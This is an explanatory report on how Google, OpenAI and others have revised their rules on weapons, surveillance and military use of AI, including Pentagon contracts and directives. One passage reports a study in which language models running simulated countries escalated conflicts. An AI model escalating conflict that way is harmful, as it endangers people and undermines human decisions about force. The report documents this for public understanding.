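# How AI companies have redefined weapons, surveillance, defensive use and harm in their own rules

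## The documents that set the rules, and how a word in them can change

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish rules about what they and their customers may not do with it, and they sometimes revise those rules in very small ways. One example is the contract between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the US Department of Defense, which the company described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). On February 28 OpenAI published wording under which its system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Two days later it announced an added sentence, under which the department must not "intentionally" use the models for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The added sentence covers domestic surveillance in general, not only "unconstrained" monitoring. But it also introduces the word "intentionally", which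 may leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

Since 2018, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Meta, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft have all set limits on weapons, surveillance or other harmful uses of their technology. Several have revised those limits more than once. Some revisions loosened the limits and others tightened them. In a few cases, a company kept its wording while a powerful customer pressed it to make changes.

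The exact words matter partly because there is little law behind them. In late February 2026, *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, reported that the US Congress had passed no legislation on how the government may use AI for national security. That left the military's own policies and whatever the companies had written.

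### Where a company can write a limit

A company can put a rule, such as a ban on surveillance, in any of five places, and the rule's force depends a good deal on which.

AI principles are a company's public statement of what it will and will not do with AI, and they are usually not a contract. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is the set of rules that customers accept when they use the company's AI. A safety framework is a published plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for what the company must do when a model reaches a set level of ability. It mostly restrains the developer rather than the customer. Large buyers, especially governments, often negotiate a separate contract. A company can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running filters, often called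 classifiers, that screen inputs and outputs.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The company alone | Nobody outside has a contractual right to; staff, investors and the press can object | Yes |
| Usage policy | The company alone, usually for all customers at once | The company, by warning a customer or closing the account | Yes, but private exceptions may not appear in it |
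| Safety framework | The company alone | Mostly the company itself, though California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish | Yes |
| Customer contract | Both parties together | Either party, by ending the contract or going to court | Usually not, unless a party releases extracts |
| Training and filters | The company, unless a contract gives the customer a say | The company, through software that acts on each request | No, apart from general descriptions |

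These layers can conflict, and the one the public can read does not necessarily take precedence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has written a standard clause, effective October 19, 2026, for contracts that supply large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause generally overrides a contractor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict. A company could therefore leave the usage policy on its website unchanged while a federal agency works under different terms.

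Under the same clause, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government may suspend its use of the model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The contractor has no comparable duty to tell the public.

Companies also disagree about which layer protects best against misuse. OpenAI argued in its February post that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, after reducing or removing the safeguards in their models. It said its own contract was stronger because OpenAI kept full discretion over its filters, ran the models only on cloud servers, and kept security-cleared staff involved. It said this arrangement let it check for itself whether the customer had crossed a red line, meaning a use that a company says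 it will not permit under any circumstances. The argument has some merit, since a company can hardly enforce a usage policy against a customer whose activity it cannot see. But OpenAI was defending a deal that a competitor had just refused. Filters also have limits, because a request to sort a list of names and addresses looks much the same whether it is for a mailing or a watchlist.

Control over filters is now also a matter of government policy. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11. It directs military and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Tightening a filter on a model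 in military use modifies that model, but the memorandum does not define "materially", so it is unclear whether a company would need permission to do so.

The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with this policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant waivers of up to one year.

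### Four ways to change "no surveillance"

Suppose a company's usage policy has the heading "No surveillance" above a single sentence, "Customers may not use our models for surveillance." The company could change what this rule forbids in at least four ways without changing the heading.

The simplest way to change a rule is to add a qualifier, a word or phrase that limits what the rule covers. If "Customers may not use our models for surveillance" becomes "Customers may not use our models for mass surveillance", a police force may now have the model read one journalist's emails and log the people she meets. The old rule forbade this, but the new one covers only surveillance of large numbers of people. Other qualifiers concern the customer's state of mind ("intentionally") or the amount of supervision ("without appropriate human oversight"). These are harder for an outsider to check because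 they depend on facts that only the customer knows.

The company could instead tie the rule to current law: "Customers may not use our models for surveillance that violates applicable law." An agency might then buy phone location records from a commercial data broker and ask the model to work out who attended a protest. If no law forbids the purchase or the analysis, the agency has complied with the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this kind of gap in a statement quoted by Security Management, writing that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only to the extent that the law "has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. Tying the rule to law also means that a legislature or a court can widen or narrow the company's limit without the company changing its policy's wording.

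A third version keeps the ban but adds an exception for some customers: "Customers may not use our models for surveillance, except where we have approved the use in writing." A border agency with written approval may now use the model to scan travellers' social media posts, while customers without approval are still bound by the old rule. Readers of the policy can see that exceptions are possible, but not who has one or what it covers.

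A company can also move a rule from one document to another. Suppose it deletes the sentence on surveillance from its usage policy and adds a new one to its AI principles, under the same heading: "We do not support surveillance." The new sentence may sound firmer, but customers do not sign up to a company's principles. An employer who has the model read staff members' private chats, to find out who is looking for another job, therefore no longer breaks any term it accepted. The company may still dislike this use and may find other grounds for closing the account, but it has given up the obvious one. The move is also easy to miss, because the usage policy shows only a deletion and the principles show only a welcome addition. Readers have to check both documents to see that the limit no longer binds customers.

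Companies can also tighten a rule just as quietly by reversing any of these edits, for example by deleting "mass" or withdrawing an exception.

### Directive 3000.09

A company that ties its limits to law or government policy is, in effect, using a rule that someone else wrote. For weapons, American contracts usually use the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). OpenAI's contract cites it by number and date.

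The directive's central requirement is that developers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase was already in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the 2023 text replaced. The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It sets out how the Pentagon may approve autonomous weapons, which its glossary defines as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

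The judgment can come earlier, when officials approve the design and when a commander decides where and for how long to use the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator.

If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires missiles that home in on it, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. If the operator instead launches a drone to search an area for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model, the directive classes the drone as an autonomous weapon. A model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group, so the drone selects the individual tanks. The directive does not forbid such a weapon, but three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three,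 including two of the same officials, must approve it again before the military puts it into use. They approve the weapon system and its intended use, and nobody has to approve each target once the system is in service.

Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption is for operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle by attacking objects such as incoming missiles when an attack comes too fast or in too great a number. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive also leaves out the CIA, the police and border agencies, because it applies only to the Department of Defense.

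"Appropriate" judgment has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the requirement into law and partly define it. Systems would have to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The association does not list approval of each strike among the requirements.

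### The January 2026 memorandum

The other policy concerns contracts. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, sent its senior leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Most of the strategy's six pages are about speed, including new projects, better access to data, and getting the latest commercial models into military hands within 30 days of their public release. The part that matters for company rules is a paragraph near the end on "Responsible AI", where Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

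Such wording, which also appears as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. It is the second of the four edits above, applied to every prohibition at once. According to Security Management, the order contradicted Anthropic's existing contract with the Pentagon and set off the dispute between them.

With such a clause in force, the company's usage policy no longer limits that customer by itself. The remaining limits are the law, any others the company negotiates, and the Pentagon's own policies. Directive 3000.09 is one of those policies. It binds people inside the department, but Congress did not enact it, and the department can rewrite it. The January memorandum also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that are not in statute. On its face, this could include parts of the directive, although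 the memorandum does not mention the directive.

In June, the president issued NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. If a company's contract sets a limit by reference to "Department policy", with no date, that limit changes each time the Pentagon revises the policy. The limit should stay the same if the clause incorporates the directive's text of January 25, 2023, as long as nothing else in the clause makes later policy apply.

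## Google, 2018 to 2026: weapons and surveillance

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google wrote its first public limits on AI after a dispute over Project Maven, a military contract under which it was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, AP reported, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles.

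In the post of June 7, 2018, Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. Seven of them were objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. Pichai then listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm" (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
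- weapons, and other technologies if their "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

How much the weapons clause prohibits depends a good deal on "principal purpose", although the clause looks the firmest because it leaves no room for weighing benefits. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, could help an air force find a convoy to bomb or a relief agency find one stranded by a flood. If Google built such software, it could argue that the principal purpose is to recognise vehicles, and that any injury comes from what the customer does next. The words "or implementation" and "directly facilitate" make that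 argument harder, and they would probably cover software that steers a missile. It is much less clear that they would cover the analysis of drone footage, so the clause may not have ruled out Maven, even though Google wrote it after Maven.

Fortune (2018) complained that nobody could tell which weapons the phrase referred to. Pichai's post also said more broadly that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", but that sentence described what Google was doing in 2018 and was not part of the list. The edition of Google's *AI Principles* current in 2024 reprinted the list without that sentence.

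The surveillance clause relies on a standard set outside the company, much as a rule tied to "applicable law" does. A reader can look up a law, but Pichai did not say which norms he meant, as Fortune also pointed out, and governments disagree widely about whom they may watch and how. The clause could also come to prohibit less without any edit by Google. If enough countries put face recognition cameras in their railway stations, the practice may become an accepted norm.

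Under the clause on overall harm, Google itself judges whether a project's benefits outweigh its harm. An outsider might show that a project had done harm, but would find it hard to show that Google had not believed the benefits would be greater.

By 2023, Google's list ended with a warning, absent from Pichai's post, that "this list may evolve".

The principles still had some effect. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, credits them with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) also describes and criticizes how Google handled its later military work.

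### What the old wording allowed

Pichai said in 2018 that Google would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Project Nimbus, a contract Google took on while the 2018 list was in force, went well beyond these examples. Under it, Google supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with AI tools (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

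The wording could accommodate Nimbus because it excluded certain technologies but no customers. A cloud service that stores files, translates documents or recognises objects in photographs does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if the buyer makes bombs. Under the seventh of the 2018 objectives, Google was also to consider whether it was providing "general-purpose tools" or developing custom solutions. By that measure, a standard cloud service is less troubling than a custom one.

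According to TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, Google responded to critics of its military cloud contracts by saying that nobody used its AI to harm humans. That claim is about what customers do with the product. It may have been true, but Google's principles gave the public no way to check it.

So the old list did not keep Google out of military work. It most clearly ruled out technology that Google built specifically to injure people, and surveillance so far outside normal practice that hardly anyone would defend it.

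### The text of February 4, 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions in its *AI Principles* with three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment", and "Collaborative progress, together". The new edition does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

| Subject | Before February 4, 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Google will not pursue technologies likely to cause it, and accepts a material risk "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" | Google develops and deploys AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
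| Weapons | Google will not pursue technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent, apart from a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google uses oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with these principles, among other aims |
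| Human control | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors for judging likely uses | No equivalent |

The clause on overall harm changed least, but it now applies to more projects. Before 2025, Google weighed benefits against risks for most projects and refused a few kinds outright, however large the benefit. It has since dropped those refusals, so it can weigh benefits against risks for those projects too. The old rules would have excluded a missile guidance system. Under the new ones, Google could decide that the system's value to a democratic country's defence substantially outweighs the harm it would do.

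The new sentence also lacks the word "only". Read literally, it commits Google to developing AI where the benefits outweigh the risks, without quite promising to hold back elsewhere. This may just be loose drafting. ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, adds "only" in its paraphrase.

The change to the clause on international law is easier to overlook because most of its wording remains. Google used to rule out projects whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Now it says its oversight should align with those principles, along with "user goals" and "social responsibility". If the user is an army whose goals conflict with someone's human rights, the text gives neither priority.

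Google deleted its bans on weapons and surveillance rather than adding a qualifier, tying them more closely to law or writing in an exception. It moved the factor about custom and general-purpose work, slightly reworded, from the principles to a blog post published the same day.

### How the public learned of the change

Google announced that it had updated its principles but did not say that it had removed anything. A notice at the top of the 2018 post reads "We've made updates to our AI Principles" and directs readers to the new page. The old list is still below the notice, so readers could compare it with the new one, but the notice gives them no reason to.

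Google gave its longer explanation in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They began with the company's annual report on responsible AI and a new version of its safety framework, then turned to the principles. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as widespread as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies now published their own guidance. They also described a global competition and said that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". They did not mention weapons, surveillance or the four exclusions.

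Journalists reported the removal within hours, though accounts differ on who was first. TechCrunch credits Bloomberg, whose article *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) drew on screenshots of the old page. Shacknews' *Google removes pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* credits the Washington Post, which used an Internet Archive copy. Either way, the discovery depended on someone outside Google having kept the old text.

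When asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the post by Hassabis and Manyika, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Jewish World Review reported that a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people.

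Hassabis gave a fuller answer later that month, during an AI summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He argued that the world had changed, since capable models were now available from many suppliers, including Chinese ones, and "Western democratic values are under threat". In his view, Google therefore had a duty to help where it was especially able to.

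This argument has some merit. If a military can buy a similar model elsewhere, a refusal by Google prevents less harm than it would have in 2018. But that is a reason to change the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing important had changed. Google's intentions may well have been the same in February as in January, but outsiders cannot inspect them as they could inspect the list.

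Hassabis also told Axios that he still did not think the world should have lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. Google's revised AI principles no longer contained a rule against such weapons.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The wording of the agreement has not been published. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms on April 28, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters and other outlets repeated its account. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full details are classified. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* notes that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed to CNBC that the department was expanding its use of Gemini, Google's main family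 of models. His statement supports the existence of the deal but does not confirm the reported wording.

The Pentagon is reportedly allowed to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", a version of the wording that Hegseth ordered in his January memorandum for all of the department's AI contracts. Work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters.

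In the reported agreement, the parties also agree that the government should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google had dropped both subjects from its principles.

That sentence covers only "mass" surveillance, and the word "domestic" leaves out people abroad. The agreement, as reported, does not define "appropriate", the adjective that Directive 3000.09 also uses for human judgment. The phrase about oversight may apply only to autonomous weapons, in which case domestic mass surveillance is always prohibited. If it also applies to surveillance, the government may carry out mass surveillance of its own population as long as suitable people supervise it.

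The verb probably matters more than any of these. In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" more naturally expresses a hope or expectation. Turner, who was still at DeepMind when the news broke, called the sentence "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Two other reported terms support that reading. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

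Suppose an analyst asks Gemini to use social media posts to rank everyone in a city by how likely they are to join a protest, and the model refuses. The Pentagon could ask Google to change the setting behind the refusal. Google could reply that the parties had agreed this sort of thing should not happen, but nothing in the reported terms lets Google block the analysis if the government considers it lawful and properly supervised. Google seems to have given up at least part of the control over filters that OpenAI says it kept.

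On April 16, OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, described Google as pushing for contract terms that would ban domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. If the summary is right, Google sought a ban but got only a statement of what should not happen.

Google did not have to change its principles to make the agreement, because the 2025 text no longer contained anything that clearly conflicted with it. The sentence about benefits and risks was unchanged when ConductAtlas captured it on September 24, 2026, five months after the deal.

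### The staff letter, the resignations and the 2018 pledge

On April 27, the day before The Information's report, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging Pichai to refuse this kind of classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google went ahead with the deal despite the letter, which later passed 600 signatures.

The 2026 letter contrasts sharply with the Maven protest, though it had fewer signatures and very little time to have any effect. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that technology workers had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. Employees who objected in 2018 could also argue that the company should have principles, and soon afterwards could hold it to a published list, which Google had removed by 2026.

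At least three people have since resigned and publicly given the Pentagon agreement as a reason:

- Turner left after Google signed, and published an account of a months-long campaign against the deal. It included draft contract language that Turner had sent to Hassabis.
- René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of the Android operating system, objected to the "any lawful purpose" terms. Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported the resignation in June.
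- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. Biddle's interview makes clear that Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, so the Pentagon agreement was not the only cause.

This is not a full count. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported only that "multiple employees" had publicly said they resigned over the deal. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced the same month that he was leaving to found a company. Turner welcomed his departure but noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon.

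Dean's position attracted attention because he had signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the pledge. Its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Hassabis also signed as an individual, and DeepMind signed as an organisation. According to Turner, DeepMind's founders had sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 on a promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes.

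The pledge is stricter than anything in Google's principles, old or new, because it has no "principal purpose" qualifier, includes no weighing of benefits, and covers support as well as direct participation. A signatory could argue that the 2026 agreement did not break the pledge, since selling a general-purpose model to a customer who might one day put it in a weapon is different from helping to build the weapon. The signatory could also point out that the parties agreed that autonomous weapons should have appropriate human oversight.

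Turner finds this unconvincing, because the Pentagon openly wants autonomous weapons and Google has signed away its ability to keep its models out of them. Turner argues that signatories still at Google should explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that the pledge no longer holds, or leave. The pledge does not define "support", so its text does not settle the matter. But selling AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons, without keeping any right to refuse that use, comes closer to support than the signatories probably had in mind in 2018.

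### Google's defence

Google has openly defended the agreement. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, answered employees' concerns on April 28. Fortune reports that management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" does this kind of work. *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google publicly described itself as one of a "broad consortium" of AI laboratories and cloud companies that support national security. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified use, so the Pentagon would have had AI even if Google had refused.

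There is also a respectable argument against giving a supplier a veto. A democratic government, unlike Google, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. An officer who depends on a system in an emergency has good reason not to want a company deciding midway whether the operation can continue. This argument is strongest where the law already sets clear limits, and weaker for AI-assisted surveillance, where the law has not kept up with the technology.

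Google also says it has kept its red lines. A spokesperson, Jenn Crider, said the company remained committed to the "private and public sector consensus" against using AI "for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Like the "internationally accepted norms" of 2018, this consensus is a standard that others can change, presumably including the Pentagon.

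The best evidence in Google's favour comes from its internal reviews. In 2025 Hassabis and Manyika promised that Google would always assess "specific work" by asking whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and Hassabis told Axios that the company had the right committees and senior people to make such decisions. Outsiders see little of this process, but it has had at least one visible result. After an ethics review, Google withdrew from a contest to build drone swarms, which are groups of drones that act together. Its published principles did not rule out weapons work and would have allowed it to continue. Turner, who has good reason to doubt the process, accepts that Google "does have an ethics review with teeth", at least on some projects.

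However, the withdrawal does not reassure Turner about the Pentagon agreement. The reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what Google would be helping to build. The Pentagon agreement covers any lawful purpose on classified networks, so they have to weigh the benefits and risks before they know what the uses are, and Google may never learn of a use that they would have rejected.

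## OpenAI's usage policies: from a military ban to case-by-case approval

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use on January 10, 2024, about a year before Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI's ban applied to customers because it was in the company's usage policy, while Google's limits were in its AI principles. OpenAI has revised the policy three times since. The current version, in force since November 20, 2026, still forbids weapons work but lets OpenAI make exceptions for partners it chooses.

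| Subject | Before January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 | From October 29, 2025 | From November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bans "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Tells users not to "harm yourself or others" | No general rule, but a list of banned uses under "Protect people" | Same approach, with some changes to the list |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Tells users not to "develop or use weapons" | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Same words |
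| Military and national security | Bans "military and warfare" | Ban deleted | Requires approval for "national security or intelligence purposes" | Requires approval for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes" |

### The ban on "military and warfare"

The oldest of these texts is OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), which merged the company's rules on use cases and on content into a single policy in February 2023. OpenAI prohibited using its models for several kinds of activity, including "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It also prohibited "high risk government decision-making", which included law enforcement and criminal justice.

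The policy treated military activity as high-risk in itself, regardless of how risky a particular use was. This layout left a little room for a customer to argue that the ban did not cover military uses unlikely to injure anyone, such as running an army's payroll. But OpenAI understood the ban broadly. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, later called it "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", in remarks carried by NBC San Diego.

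Some users checked their work against the ban. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), researchers put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries and recorded how often they escalated conflicts. They concluded that the study did not break OpenAI's rules, mainly because it was a simulation with no real-world deployment.

However, the Pentagon seems to have used OpenAI's models despite the ban. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban* summarises a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the department experimented in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that offers OpenAI's models. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms. If the report is right, OpenAI's policy applied only to customers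 who came to OpenAI directly.

### The rewrite of January 2024

OpenAI's January 2024 policy dropped the words "military and warfare". It began by stating that users should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", a line quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military*. It then barred them from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

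The new wording was broader in two respects. The old policy named only the development of weapons, while the new one also named their use and no longer limited its rule on harm to physical harm.

But the deletion loosened the policy much more than these changes tightened it, because most of what an army does doesn't directly involve weapons. Soldiers plan routes, repair trucks, read intercepted messages and order supplies. Under the old policy, a staff officer could not use ChatGPT to schedule fuel deliveries for a tank brigade about to attack. Under the new one, the officer could argue that writing a delivery schedule neither develops nor uses a weapon.

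Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, similarly suggested in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* that the change might let OpenAI support military operations as long as its tools stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought this was a disingenuous place to draw the line, since a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

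The rule against harming others might have covered some of this work, but it was weaker than the rule it replaced. The old policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, whatever the user intended. The new one banned using the service "to harm" anyone, which more naturally describes harm the user intends or directly causes. The fuel schedule helps the tanks reach the people they will fire at, but the officer could say that the schedule itself harms nobody. When The Intercept asked whether the rule covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say. He did confirm that nobody, "including the military", was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property.

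Even after the deletion, OpenAI's written rules on weapons were stricter than those of most developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found that only seven developers, including OpenAI but not Google, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content.

OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the ban. In the policy's changelog entry for January 10, 2024, it wrote, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." The guidance was more service-specific, since OpenAI had added separate rules for developers and for people who build custom versions of ChatGPT. The claim that the policies were clearer is harder to defend, at least for military customers, because OpenAI had replaced a plain ban with a rule that its own spokesperson would not fully explain.

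The Intercept reported the deletion on January 12, two days after it took effect. The change was easy to miss in such a large rewrite. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for a project that records changes to companies' terms, described the new general rules as having "integrated the preexisting restrictions" and did not mention the military.

### The cybersecurity defence

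In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, OpenAI defended the change by pointing to its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to encourage new tools for securing open-source software. The company said it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old ban. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16, Makanju also cited early talks with the US government about ways to help prevent suicide among veterans, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

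The DARPA project was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which teams built systems to find and fix software flaws automatically. Open-source software runs in power grids and factories as well as on personal computers, so the work had civilian value. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the competitors technology and expertise.

However, DARPA (2023) announced OpenAI's part in the contest on August 9, 2023, five months before OpenAI deleted the ban. OpenAI may have thought that the ban did not apply because fixing civilian software is hardly warfare, in which case it could take part without changing the policy. Or it may have thought that the ban did or might apply, which would have been a good reason to amend the policy, but it joined the project before doing so. The Washington Times (2024) asked OpenAI about the rewrite and whether the DARPA work had violated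 its rules. The company replied that it had made the changes to provide clarity, which is consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI might have removed the doubt by keeping "military and warfare" and adding a narrow exception, such as "except for work to secure civilian software, or to provide health care to service members and veterans". That would have allowed both of its examples and kept the fuel schedule under the ban.

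Such an exception would have needed careful wording, because a system that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender, and OpenAI would have had to revise it whenever it found another military project it wanted to allow. OpenAI could have avoided most of that work by banning military use "without our review and approval". By October 2025 its policy had such a clause for national security.

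The DARPA work therefore explains why OpenAI wanted to change the ban, but not why it deleted it. Felix may have given a fuller explanation when he told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work and to have "the ability to have these discussions". An exception for two projects would not have given it that ability. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but "clearer" describes the change poorly.

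### October 2025: weapons and approval

OpenAI made a smaller revision on January 29, 2025, which its changelog describes as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". The next full text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), took effect on October 29, 2025, and replaced the separate sets of rules with one set for all of the company's products. Some of its wording may date from the January revision.

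It bans weapons in more detail than the earlier texts, covering "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. "Procurement" extends the ban to buying weapons, so a supply officer may not use ChatGPT to compare bids for artillery shells. Because the ban also names conventional weapons, it is hard to argue that OpenAI was worried only about weapons of mass destruction.

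The policy also forbids use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". For military customers, this was stricter than the January 2024 text, because an officer working on a fuel schedule, for example, now needed OpenAI's permission. It was still looser than the 2023 text, which offered no way to get permission.

OpenAI has replaced its general rule against harming yourself or others with a list of banned uses, including threats, self-harm promotion, violence and weapons. A list is easier to apply, but it gives critics less basis for objecting to a harmful use that OpenAI did not anticipate. OpenAI does reserve the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", but that doesn't tell customers what they may not do.

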